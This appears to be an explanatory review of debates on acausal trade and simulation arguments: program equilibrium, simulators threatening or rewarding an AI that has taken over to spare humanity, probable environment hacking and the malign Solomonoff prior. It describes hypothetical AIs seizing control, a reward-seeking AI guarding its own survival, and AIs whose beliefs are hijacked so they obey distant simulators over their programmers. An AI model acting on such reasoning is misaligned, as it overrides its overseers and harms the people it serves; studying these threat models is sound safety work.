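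The simple program is fragile. If one player adds a space, or writes "if different, defect" instead of "if identical, cooperate", the programs no longer match and both defect. Checking for signs of cooperation can be just as unreliable. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched an opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A target could try the same trick to look like a refuser, as could a threatener to look unconditional.

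More robust programs respond to what the other program does. The obvious method is to simulate it, but in the threat game this can go on forever. A threatener's program might run the target's to see whether it gives in, while the target's program runs the threatener's to see whether it would back off, so neither would ever finish. Armstrong warned that the programs in his model could get stuck in loops if they met other kinds of agents. Oesterheld's programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating anything, which ends the chain. Programs can also prove things about each other's behaviour, which *Acausal normalcy* recommends as needing less computation than simulation and avoiding the endless regress.

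Researchers still have no formal definition of the robustness they are looking for, and Oesterheld told Filan that it remains an intuitive idea. An extra space in a program's code clearly should not cause a conflict, but it is much less clear how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time or has a slightly different idea of cooperation.

These results show that agents who can read each other's code can sometimes sustain outcomes they couldn't otherwise, but not that such agents will avoid threats. In the table, a target program that always refuses is in equilibrium with a threatener program that threatens only targets that give in. But a target program that always gives in is also in equilibrium with a threatener program that always threatens. In that second equilibrium, a target that switched to refusing would lose 100 instead of 10.

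In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to cooperate. But the target and the threatener want different equilibria, and moving from one to the other always makes one of them worse off. DiGiovanni calls the first a collective action problem and the second a bargaining problem, and argues that program equilibrium solves only the first. DiGiovanni thinks the most promising approach to the second is a proposal by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer for agreements that leave neither party worse off than it would have been without an agreement, but doesn't think the proposal is certain to work.

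The simulators can inspect their copy of the AI as closely as they like, but the AI can't read their program to check whether they spare refusers, so the two sides are not playing a program game in the full sense. The AI has to choose its policy using its own estimate of how many simulators would punish it regardless, and it could be wrong and never find out.

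## When the simulators can offer a certain reward

The target can keep threateners away by refusing threats, but if it also refused rewards, it would keep away simulators who have something it wants. Suppose simulators can run one copy of the AI and give it ten planets for complying. In return, they hope to save a planet in another world, which they value as much as 30 of their own. The table shows each side's gain in planets, with the target's first, and leaves out the small amount of resources needed to run the copy.

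| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators run the copy and pay if it complies | 9, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Simulators do nothing | −1, 30 | 0, 0 |

In the threat game, the target's best possible payoff was 0, so it wanted threateners to ignore it. In this game, it gets 0 if its policy is to refuse and 9 if it complies and the simulators deliver the reward. An LDT target therefore complies if it expects the simulators to reward a policy of complying. A CDT target with a credence of 0.5 that it is the copy also complies. The two theories disagree about mechanical blackmail, but neither gives the target a general reason to refuse a genuine offer.

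The bottom row of the table, however, shows a risk to the AI. If the AI would spare the planet anyway, the simulators do best by building nothing, since they then get 30 instead of 20, and the AI loses its planet without getting a reward. The AI should comply only if it thinks the simulators will reward it, and it has to decide this without seeing them.

Even if the AI were certain that the simulators would keep their word, complying would still be a gamble. The simulators can guarantee a reward only to a copy that complies, because they can't reach the unsimulated AI. If they could guarantee ten planets to every instance that complied, the AI would gain nine by complying, whether or not it was simulated. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.5 that it is the copy, and thinks the simulators would keep their word with probability 0.8. The expected reward for complying is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 =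 4 planets. Certainty that the simulators would keep their word would raise this to 5, but the AI would still have an even chance of being the unsimulated instance, which gives up a planet and gets nothing.

### Choosing before knowing which instance it is

An AI that counts planets wherever they are doesn't face this gamble when it compares policies, provided it is sure that both worlds exist. Even if it doesn't know which instance it is, it knows that a policy of complying gains ten planets in one world and loses one planet in the other, for a net gain of nine.

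The same comparison applies when the simulators run more copies. Suppose they run 1,000 copies and pay 0.01 planet to each one that complies, and there is one unsimulated AI in a world with the same weight as the simulators' world. (A world's weight is how much it counts in the AI's calculation, which may be its probability or, if all the worlds exist, its share of reality.) An AI choosing a policy compares a gain of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 planets with a loss of 1.

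A copy that reasons from its own credence reaches the same answer. It assigns probability 1,000/1,001 to being simulated and 1/1,001 to being unsimulated, so complying has an expected gain of about 0.00999 planets and an expected loss of about 0.000999. Both amounts are smaller than before, but the gain is still ten times the loss.

In general, if there are N copies, each gets r, and the simulators' world has w times the weight of the unsimulated one, complying is the better policy when wNr > C. The odds that an instance is simulated are wN to 1, so multiplying the odds by r and comparing the result with C gives the same condition. N and r matter only through their product, which is the total reward the simulators give out. If they have ten planets to give, they could give one copy all ten or a million copies 0.00001 planet each, and the AI would have the same reason to comply.

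In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected utility. He would still rather give ten planets to each of a million copies than ten million planets to one, because the first AI to take over may not be a perfect maximiser and might take the argument more seriously if it thought it was very probably simulated. Running the extra copies would take few resources compared with the planets.

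Large rewards would also persuade an AI that did not take a larger number of copies as evidence that it was simulated. If its credence in being simulated stayed at 0.5, it would refuse a reward of 0.01 planet, because the expected gain of 0.005 would be smaller than the expected loss of 0.5. It would accept a reward of ten planets, for an expected gain of 5.

An AI that wins could also run copies of its own early life, and one commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that it might need far fewer than humanity. Suppose humanity succeeds in 1 per cent of worlds and runs 1,000 copies in each. An AI that wins in the other 99 per cent needs about 100 copies in each world to make a young AI roughly 90 per cent confident that it is not in a human simulation. But the commenter doubted that either side would gain anything by competing to run more copies. A paperclip maximiser can reward its own copies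 only with planets it already controls, so running them creates no extra paperclips and gives a young AI no new reason to refuse.

Greenblatt argued that the simulators may not need simulations at all. If the AI uses LDT and values each extra planet about equally, the simulators only have to predict its actions accurately and reward it accordingly. This might avoid the moral problem of creating a conscious AI. Matolcsi replied that running copies might be the only way to get accurate predictions, and that he wanted a scheme that would also work on an AI with a cruder decision theory.

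Another commenter thought the deal was rigged, because the simulators know which world the AI is in and the AI doesn't. He compared them to someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and then offers a bet on heads at 99 to 1. That person would offer the bet only when he was going to win, but the simulators make the offer only in worlds where they will have to provide the reward. The AI has more reason to worry that there are too few simulators.

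### Rewards that take almost nothing to provide

The simulators can reward a paperclip maximiser only with real matter. They might refuse to give some other AIs planets, even if they had them, because the AI would use them for something atrocious. Matolcsi would then look for a substitute. If an AI loved fox-hunting, he might give it 30 planets instead of ten, provided that it hunted robot foxes that felt nothing. He concedes that some AIs might accept no substitute, and that such an AI would have no reason to spare anyone.

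An AI that cares only about its own reward signal, the number used to score its performance in training, would be much easier to reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable AI of this kind would want to take control of whatever produces the signal, so that it could keep the signal at its maximum forever. It would therefore care a great deal about its own survival. If it is in a simulation, the simulators already control the signal. They can set it to the maximum and leave it there, and they would need only a server to do this, not ten planets.

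Running more copies does help the simulators influence this AI. Suppose it cares only about the instance it turns out to be, and values permanent maximum reward at 1. If it is unsimulated, sparing people lowers its chance of getting that reward by one percentage point, perhaps because they might build a rival. With one simulated copy, the gain from complying is 100 times the loss. With 1,000 copies, it is 100,000 times the loss, because the simulators can give every copy the full reward just by adding servers.

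A CDT agent with these goals would comply. As Soares argued, the copying can itself amount to a threat for this kind of AI, so an LDT agent might refuse in order to discourage simulators from making copies.

The AI must also work out what earns the reward. According to *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), Bostrom's anthropic capture applies to an AI with easily satisfied goals, which may do whatever it expects its simulators to reward. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who suspect they are in a simulation should live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. An AI might draw the same conclusion. The paper proposes Simulation Theology, which would give AIs a belief that the simulation exists for humanity's development and that their own continuation depends on protecting people. The simulators could offer an almost unlimited reward, but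 it would achieve nothing if the AI thought they wanted entertainment.

The certainty of a reward matters more to an AI whose satisfaction has an upper limit. Suppose an AI's satisfaction with x planets is x/(x + 10), which never exceeds 1. Ten planets for certain are worth 0.5 to this AI, while a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 planets is worth about 0.01. A paperclip maximiser would value the two offers equally.

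The limit also reduces what the AI gives up by complying. If it is unsimulated and controls a million planets, losing one lowers its satisfaction by about one part in a hundred billion. If a simulated copy would otherwise get nothing, a certain reward of ten planets is enough to make the AI comply whenever its credence that it is simulated exceeds about one in 50 billion.

An AI that is so easy to please is also easy for others to exploit. Greenblatt pointed out that if a few servers are enough to win its obedience, other simulators will also compete for it, and they will offer larger and larger rewards until a few servers are no longer enough. The AI may end up obeying whoever runs the most copies. Matolcsi agreed that this made a large concession from such an AI less likely, but he thought there was some chance that descendants of humanity would be the first simulators it considered. Another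 commenter doubted that an AI open to such arguments could take over the world, since people would learn to exploit it first.

### Whether the simulators would pay

Simulators whose offer works have to reward every copy that complies, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. By the time the reward is due, they have nothing more to gain from the copy, because rewarding it can't change what an unsimulated AI does in another world. Simulators who followed CDT would therefore keep their planets, and would have had no reason to run the copy. The scheme can work on an AI that follows CDT, but the simulators themselves need to follow something like LDT, or to have made a promise they will keep for its own sake.

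A promise made before anyone has built a powerful AI can have an ordinary causal effect. The worlds where humanity succeeds and the worlds where it fails share the past in which the promise was made, so an AI in either can read it. This is why Matolcsi originally wanted to commit himself. He was afraid that an AI would kill everyone he knew, and giving up ten planets to prevent that seemed a small sacrifice. But he could imagine feeling differently a million years after humanity had succeeded, when everyone he loved was safe and the ten planets had other uses. He described the commitment as his current self yelling at his future self.

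Buck Shlegeris, an AI-safety researcher, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade might be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Another commenter thought no stronger commitment was possible, and compared attempting one to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the money that way. The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that people with plenty of money hardly notice a small loss, but a future utilitarian might be able to turn every planet into more happy lives and would miss each planet given up.

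The AI doesn't need to be sure that such promises will hold. If there is a 50% chance that the successful civilisation will run 1,000 copies and give them ten planets in total, the policy of complying gains five planets on average and loses one. Matolcsi eventually settled for a weaker promise to argue for the scheme and put a significant part of his own resources into it if humanity succeeds, he is alive to see it, it would still take few resources and no serious new objection has appeared.

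Greenblatt thought that promises made now were mostly unnecessary, since people who followed LDT would reward the AI anyway. He was more worried about whether the AI could foresee that they would. It has to decide during its takeover, or soon afterwards, whether to spare people, and at that point it may still be bad at predicting what an advanced civilisation will do. If its decision doesn't depend on whether it would really be rewarded, people have no reason to reward it, and if it realises this, it has no reason to spare anyone. He thought a clear, binding commitment might solve the problem, because an AI can understand a commitment more easily than it can model a civilisation.

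An AI that has complied will grow less confident of a reward the longer it goes without one. Suppose it starts with even odds between being in an unsimulated world and being in a simulation whose simulators will reward it, and expects 80 per cent of such simulators to do so within a year. After a year without a reward, the odds that it is in such a simulation fall to one to five. If it expects 80 per cent of the remaining simulators to reward it in the second year, and no reward arrives, the odds fall to one to 25. A reward of ten planets is enough only if the odds are better than one to ten, so the AI would now want its planet back.

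A threat can stay credible for longer than a promise of reward, because a target that complies expects nothing to happen whether the threat was real or empty, and could find out which only by refusing. But the delay in payment protects nobody if the AI can reverse its compliance, and makes no difference if it can't. An AI that has permanently rewritten itself to spare people, or handed its power to a successor, may discover that it was never going to be paid but be unable to do anything about it. The unsimulated AI in Matolcsi's scheme is always in this position.

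Dishonest simulators could take advantage of this by demanding something irreversible and then withholding the reward. They wouldn't damage their reputation, since the copy they cheated can't warn any other instance. An AI can protect itself only by predicting, before it complies, that they would cheat.

### The dispute over the price

Even honest simulators may be unable to afford the planet they want. Soares and Matolcsi argued about this at length, and most of their disagreement concerns the quantities in one condition. Let w be the total weight of the worlds where humanity succeeds, divided by the total weight of those where an AI takes over. Let f be the fraction of their resources that the successful worlds spend on rewards, and let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. If the worlds are equally rich and the AI values all resources equally, it gains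 from the trade when

wf > c.

If humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of worlds, w is 0.25. If sparing people delays the AI by a year, c is one part in a hundred million by Matolcsi's highest estimate. The successful worlds would then have to spend a little more than one part in 25 million of their resources.

Soares thought that w might be far too small. He was considering Everett branches, the worlds into which reality constantly divides according to one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Someone may give humanity a 20 per cent chance because they don't know whether the problem is easy or hard. Nearly all branches from this point may still go the same way, so it doesn't follow that 20 per cent of them succeed. If success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, then w is about 2^-75, or roughly one in 38 billion trillion. The survivors couldn't secure a single star for the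 others even if they gave up everything they had.

Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it marks the point where a star becomes too much to offer. It wasn't an estimate of humanity's chances today. He guessed that the surviving fraction was much smaller still for people who share a history with the victims almost until the end.

Matolcsi saw no reason to consider only futures that branch from the present. A civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could think of the same scheme, and its existence would give an AI here the same reason to comply. He also thought that accidents could change the outcome within a few years. His example was a war over Taiwan that halts the production of computer chips while the president of El Salvador happens to hear a good pitch for designer babies. He asked why Soares was working on AI safety if the result was almost settled.

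Greenblatt approached this question with a calculation, assuming that Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion. Whether a particular person is born depends on tiny accidents, so one bit of quantum randomness some 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like Soares existed. That bit would change the chance of success by about 2^-33, which is far more than 2^-75. Even ten bits of luck ten years ago might have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work, which would reduce the risk by about one in ten trillion.

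Soares agreed that 75 bits could do a great deal over 50 years, because they could change who was born. But he thought his work was worthwhile because of the worlds where the outcome is still open, even if other worlds had almost no chance. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that an AI can tell which sort of world it is in.

If the AI is as uncertain as people are, the reward needed to make it comply rises surprisingly little. For example, it might have a credence of 0.1 that half of all civilisations like ours succeed, and 0.9 that none do. The policy of complying then gains 0.1 × 0.5 × f and loses (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) × c, so f has to be more than 19 times c. If complying means a year's delay, f has to be more than about one part in five million. One commenter noted that an AI would have to gather evidence about human abilities before it could be nearly certain that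 humans were bound to fail. In Matolcsi's scheme, it has to commit before it has investigated much.

Matolcsi suggested several ways to keep the AI uncertain. The simulators could copy civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI in a badly run world would suspect that better-run ones existed. They could also place the simulated worlds in a much smaller universe, so that an AI would suspect its simulators were enormously rich. Greenblatt doubted that the second idea would work on an AI with a good decision theory, since a world with more weight should take correspondingly more resources to buy.

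The scheme still fails at some level of w. Matolcsi conceded that if only one branch in a billion succeeded, its people would struggle to offer an AI enough to accept a year's delay. With the figures above, they would need ten times the resources they had. They could still give a planet to an AI that didn't mind waiting.

Soares also doubted that the survivors would know whom to pay. Simulators can discover what their own copy wants, but he thought that nearly all the AIs they could invent would never have existed anywhere. He compared this to a gas that started out compressed in one corner of a box. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of its particles today, but hardly any of those arrangements would return to that corner if time ran backwards. If only one invented AI in 2^50 matched a real one, almost all the payments would go to AIs with no real counterpart in control of a planet.

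Matolcsi replied that the copy doesn't have to match any particular AI, as long as neither can tell which it is. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed and each of these runs two copies. A young AI that knows only this should think it is simulated with probability 2/3. Learning the strength of gravity on its planet, or the name of the person who made it, won't change that probability if those facts are equally likely in a simulated world and a real one.

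He then proposed a bet on the question, to be settled by judges. While they were drafting the terms, Soares changed his mind and withdrew the objection. He acknowledged that simulators don't even have to invent an AI, because they could watch for an alien species in their own region that was about to build one. But he thought this made the simulation unnecessary. The simulators could introduce themselves and buy the AI's makers from it for a star, instead of hiding and rewarding it later. Soares expected that such buyers would often have strange purposes, so the people they bought might not enjoy the result.

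He also objected that the survivors would have better uses for the planets. He guessed that one large flourishing universe was worth more than two half as large, in which case the survivors would lose by trading even if the trade itself took no resources. Matolcsi answered that the survivors don't all have to agree. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could supply one part in a hundred million of it. The number would be higher in practice, because humanity's chance of success may be below one half and the AI needs a margin of profit. Another commenter asked why anyone who wanted more people on more Earths wouldn't just create them in their own universe, but Matolcsi's aim is to save people who would otherwise be killed.

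The survivors might have to compete with other offers. An AI that had taken over another world might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned one into staples. Matolcsi doubted that many such AIs would offer more than humanity. An AI that values every planet equally won't give up ten of its own for one somewhere else unless the other world has much more weight. Many humans would make that trade, because they care far more about keeping one inhabited Earth than about having a few more planets.

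Greenblatt's preferred version is a kind of insurance, in which many civilisations expect the successful ones to support the rest. If one in 1,000 succeeded, each successful civilisation would have to spend about one part in 100,000 of its resources to cover a year's delay everywhere. Soares thought the premiums would be high, because civilisations that look equally incompetent would tend to fail together, and a more competent one might prefer to insure itself with others like it. He compared the proposal to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the small print, since each civilisation would have to join before working out how likely it is to fail. Greenblatt replied that people do buy insurance before they know whether they will need it, and that it is usually too late to buy it once they know.

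### Holding out for more

If both sides can gain from the trade, the target may question whether to accept the first offer that makes it better off. Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide ten units, and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

A responder who accepts anything above zero can expect very low offers. One who rejects everything below five encourages an even split, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers four. Yudkowsky's rule, which Samin adapted for threats, does better. If the proposer offers four and keeps six, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have gained more by offering an even split. The responder still expects about 3.3. For an offer of one, the probability must be below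 5/9, since the proposer would keep nine.

An LDT target can therefore have reason to refuse some genuine offers. By this rule, even the ten planets in the table are too few to make the AI comply every time. The simulators gain 20 and the AI gains nine, for a total of 29 and a fair share of 14.5 each. The AI should comply with a probability just below 14.5/20, or about 72 per cent. The people on the unsimulated planet would then have more than a one in four chance of losing it. To make the AI always comply, the simulators would have to pay 15.5 planets.

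That calculation requires the AI to know how much the simulators value the planet, and to agree with them about what is fair. If it thinks it deserves seven units out of ten and they offer five, it will accept with a probability of less than 3/5, even though they believe they have been generous. The AI also never sees an offer, so it has to estimate what they would give. Giving more helps the simulators only if the AI can foresee it.

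The simulators have an advantage in this bargaining because they can run the AI as often as they like. They could give different copies different evidence about how generous simulators tend to be, and find the smallest reward for which the AI complies. An AI that foresees this should decide the least it will accept without regard to how little the simulators hope to offer, just as it would ignore a threatener's commitment. The simulators may be equally stubborn, in which case neither side gets anything.

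Competition among simulators could help the AI more than stubbornness does. If several civilisations want different things from the same AI, each has to offer at least as much as the AI could get from the others. An AI that wants only to survive has less to bargain for, because once the simulators have guaranteed its survival, a larger reward is worth nothing to it.

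## When the simulators act through the AI's beliefs

In the schemes described so far, the simulators give the AI a reason to comply, and the AI can refuse. They might also get what they want by changing what the AI believes about its surroundings. If they run enough copies of it, "I am simulated" can become the most likely explanation of everything it observes. If its goal or its predictions depend on that explanation, the AI may serve the simulators without ever considering an offer.

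### Probable environment hacking

Yudkowsky's 2016 article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* calls this "probable environment hacking". His example is an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers really meant. It works out who caused the keystrokes it receives, models those people and tries to do what they wanted. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs 999 copies of this AI and sends them all the same keystrokes. The AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it is 99.9% confident that the superintelligence caused its keystrokes. It concludes that the superintelligence is probably the programmer it should serve. The unsimulated AI reasons in the same way, so its real programmers lose control of it.

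A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this weakness, because it wants the same thing whoever typed the keystrokes. Simulators have to threaten or reward it.

Yudkowsky expects the hack to succeed by default under three conditions:

- The AI works out the causes of its observations by treating itself as one of the things in the world, so it considers which of several identical AIs it might be.
- It thinks distant superintelligences probably use LDT and care about what happens in the part of the universe that it could come to control.
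- New beliefs about its surroundings can change what it is trying to do.

The second condition matters because the superintelligence never acts directly on the unsimulated AI, so all the damage comes from the AI's own model of what a distant superintelligence would do. A superintelligence that uses LDT takes into account that the AI is modelling it, and sees that running some copies could give it control of a vast region. The AI foresees this and concludes that the copies exist. The superintelligence would prefer that the AI believe in the copies without anyone having to run them.

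Yudkowsky is wary of any design in which the AI's beliefs alone could lead to a catastrophe. Programmers could add a check that depends on a direct signal, such as a switch they press themselves, because a distant superintelligence can't press it.

### The universal prior

The AI's confidence that it is simulated depends partly on its prior, the credences it has before it sees any evidence. Ray Solomonoff published the most ambitious formal proposal for a prior in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) presents it as a way to predict the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. The sequence can encode almost anything, including the output of an AI's camera.

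Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs that print such sequences. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor discards any program whose output conflicts with the data, then uses the weights of the remaining programs to calculate the probability of the next bit.

Sterkenburg shows that a predictor that mixes others in this way can't do much worse than the best of them. He measures errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. For example, if the predictor gave that outcome a probability of 1/1,024, its loss is ten bits. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most −log₂ of the program's starting weight, however long the sequence is. For a program 100 bits long, that limit is 100 bits.

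He doubts that this makes the method universal, because nobody can run it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit that it considers at most 50 per cent likely. A predictor that learns every computable pattern is therefore uncomputable, so a real AI would have to use an approximation.

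Christiano argues that some of the short programs contain people with plans of their own. A short program can compute a universe with simple laws, where intelligent life eventually evolves. The inhabitants might realise that somebody in another universe relies on the universal prior. They could simulate that person's world and reproduce the data the person is trying to predict, so that the program containing them keeps its weight. When the person faces an important decision, the inhabitants can alter the data. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's 2020 account of the argument, the simplest way to predict a human's observations might even be to run another universe and pick out its simulation of ours.

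The limit on log loss does not rule this out. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a 2025 post by Cole Wyeth, a defender of Solomonoff's method proposes a computable version that includes only programs below a certain length and running time, and argues that the limit on its losses keeps it well behaved. A critic replies that programs containing manipulators also predict well on average, and that the manipulators can save their errors for the moments that matter. A limit of 100 bits would let them give the truth a probability of 1/1,024 on ten occasions. According to another comment, a limit on running time usually excludes our universe as a hypothesis, because it takes far too long to compute. The method then has to rely on whatever faster predictors it finds, and some of these may have goals.

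### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth used to think that Christiano had not described an attack, because if the universal prior is a good guide to what is real and gives a high probability to being simulated, people should take that probability seriously too. Wyeth partly changed position after talking to other researchers at a conference, and now explains the argument with two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, an agent uses the universal prior to make predictions. Adversaria is another simple universe, with a civilisation that wants to influence Predictoria. Its members simulate important decision makers in Predictoria and intervene just after they decide. An agent in Predictoria that expects this may choose whatever it thinks the simulators would approve of.

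Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, compares the lengths of the two programs that could explain the agent's observations. He assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics. The civilisation in Adversaria has colonised its universe and built a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of the planet Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The shortest programs have these lengths:

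Real planet: K(P) + K(ICs_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | …)

One reconstruction: K(P) + K(ICs_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | …)

K(X) is the length of the shortest program that produces X, and K(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X given Y as input. P stands for the laws of physics, which take the same number of bits to specify in both cases.

ICs_P and ICs_A are the starting conditions of the two universes. Adversaria's starting conditions, ICs_A, need not be more complicated than ICs_P. The program doesn't have to describe a civilisation, its computers or its nanobots, because they develop by themselves once the universe starts running.

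Ptr_P and Ptr_Sim are pointers that specify where in the universe to find the planet. Wei Dai thinks pointing to a reconstruction takes about as many bits as pointing to the original.

Suppose that specifying either the real planet or any one reconstruction takes 400 bits for the laws, 100 for the starting conditions and 300 for the pointer. Each then has a weight of 2^−800, so a trillion reconstructions together have a trillion times the weight of the real planet. Wei Dai also has to assume that civilisations like Predictoria's turn into simulators fairly often. If only one in 1,000 does, the reconstructions' combined weight falls by a factor of 1,000, but they still outweigh the real planet by a billion to one.

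The factor of a trillion depends on how the pointer works. If the shortest pointer is a set of coordinates, it takes 300 bits to reach any one of the reconstructions, the same as for the real planet, and the reconstructions' weights add up. But the shortest pointer might be a description, such as "the planet where a certain kind of civilisation arose". A description that leads to the simulators would need another 40 bits to specify one of their trillion reconstructions, so all the reconstructions together would have only as much weight as the real planet. One commenter on Wyeth's post similarly denies that a civilisation gets a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

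Wyeth at first rejected the malign-prior argument because a program for the simulation also has to locate the agent. But the simulators care only about decision makers, so the agent is easier to find among their simulations. A program for the real Predictoria needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot, because the data could also have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust.

For example, suppose it takes 260 bits to find this sensor in the real Predictoria, 150 bits to describe Adversaria, and 100 bits to pick out the agent from the simulated decision makers. Both programs must also specify Predictoria's laws, so these don't affect the comparison. The program for the simulation is then ten bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight.

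By Wyeth's reasoning, the advantage can't be very large. A program could run Adversaria just to learn what intelligent beings are like, then use that to locate one in the real Predictoria. This would take little more than 250 bits, so the shortest program for the real Predictoria can't be much longer than that.

Wyeth thinks this advantage comes from a mistake in the universal prior. Anything that makes predictions about a universe from the inside must be a physical part of it, but the universal prior doesn't take this into account. If it did, finding the agent in the real Predictoria might take only 100 bits, and the program for the simulation would be 150 bits longer. Wyeth compares the mistake to that of someone who is amazed to be a thinking being rather than a rock, and infers that a thinking creator made the universe and must be obeyed.

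Experience might correct the mistake. Suppose the AI starts by giving the real and simulated worlds equal weight, and that at each important moment the simulators intervene in half of the simulations they have not yet altered. If the AI sees no intervention in ten such moments, it should give the simulated worlds 1/1,024 of the real world's weight. Wei Dai points out that the simulators can prevent this by stopping the simulations they have altered and using the computers to run new ones from an unaltered copy.

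Wyeth replies that a complete program for a simulation must also specify when the simulators intervene, and that only a limited number of moments can have short descriptions. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or less, for example, so moments with such a short description must eventually become rare. The agent should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, but this could take many years. In the meantime, its belief that it might be in one could affect important decisions.

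### What the argument requires

Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there without help. If the program had to describe intelligent beings directly, it would be shorter to use that description to find the agent in the real Predictoria. Life also has to evolve fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late moment in a universe's history takes more bits. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. Wyeth suspects that this desire rests on a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with manipulators in other universes, which could be difficult because none of them can compute the universal prior, so they can't predict exactly what the others will do.

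Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it. The agent there also has to be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

A commenter on Wyeth's post doubts that an agent could work out what its simulators want, because the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any values they might have. Wyeth answers that if there were only one universe like Adversaria, the agent could in principle predict its inhabitants' values. If there were many such universes, their inhabitants' values might still have enough in common to push the agent in one direction.

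Wyeth finds no logical flaw in the malign-prior argument but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. A real robot could only run an approximation of Solomonoff's method, and nobody has shown that an approximation would have the same weakness.

### Matolcsi's Oracle

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humans in a dispute with an alien civilisation ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in. The humans would probably win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust.

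The Oracle reasons that short simulations of an Oracle at a moment like this need very little computing power, so there may be millions of them for each real case. It also estimates that civilisations running such simulations are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's. Those civilisations will show the Oracle a president who approves if it favours giving in and disapproves if it favours war. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and the humans hand over their territory.

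Suppose there are a million simulations for every real Oracle, and the real president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. The Oracle would estimate the chance that the president approves at less than one in a million for war and more than 99.9999 per cent for giving in. Because nearly all the Oracle's instances are simulated, these estimates are right for nearly all of them, but they are disastrous for the real people who asked.

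Matolcsi's simulators gain their influence by running many simulations in a big universe, while Christiano's might run only one, in a simple universe and at a place that is easy to point to. Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is needed only if reality is infinite. In that case, there are infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, and their proportions are undefined without some system of weights. Even if life couldn't evolve inside a very short program, the Oracle would still be vulnerable, because its simulators could live in a universe like ours.

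Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for probabilities when they cared about expected value. A real decision determines the fate of planets and so matters far more than one in a short simulation, which affects almost nothing. If the real decision matters a trillion times as much as a simulated one, it outweighs a million simulations by a million to one, and the humans should go to war. Simulators can still influence an AI that reasons this way by promising it something valuable outside the simulation, such as the ten planets in Matolcsi's own scheme. He considers this a fair deal that the AI should take into account.

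One commenter objects that simulators with opposite aims cancel each other out. Matolcsi replies that nearly all simulators would benefit if humans gave power to an AI that worked out what simulators tend to want and then did it. Another commenter expects companies to train such exploitable reasoning out of their models long before they build anything superhuman. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training won't produce an Oracle like his, and thinks the scenario has little relevance to the near future.

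### Why causal decision theory is no protection

An AI that follows CDT never tries to influence anyone in another universe, but a commenter on Wyeth's post calls it an enormous misconception that this makes the AI safe from simulators. The commenter imagines a CDT agent that can accurately simulate alien civilisations. It discovers that the typical civilisation has provably promised to run trillions of simulations of the agent and to reward the copies richly for doing what that civilisation wants. The agent concludes that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in such simulations. As in the planet scheme, it complies for ordinary causal reasons. At odds of 999 to one, the reward only has to be worth slightly more than a thousandth of what the agent gives up.

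Another commenter replies that a CDT agent deals only with the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. But a perfect simulation gives the agent no evidence to correct its belief until the simulators intervene or fail to deliver a promised reward, which may be too late.

### Can a policy of refusal change what the AI believes?

One commenter on Wyeth's post, who is optimistic about LDT agents, thinks the reasoning that protects them from threats also solves the problem of malign priors. If an agent would ignore simulators, they have no reason to simulate it, so it can conclude that they haven't. The commenter therefore suspects that the argument that the universal prior is malign reveals a flaw in CDT and EDT more than in the prior itself.

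A critic answers that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that it gets this model from its prior. The agent doesn't recognize manipulators in the prior as manipulators, because it just believes that the world is a certain way. It can't reject those beliefs as manipulation, since the judgment that they are manipulation would be another belief from the same prior.

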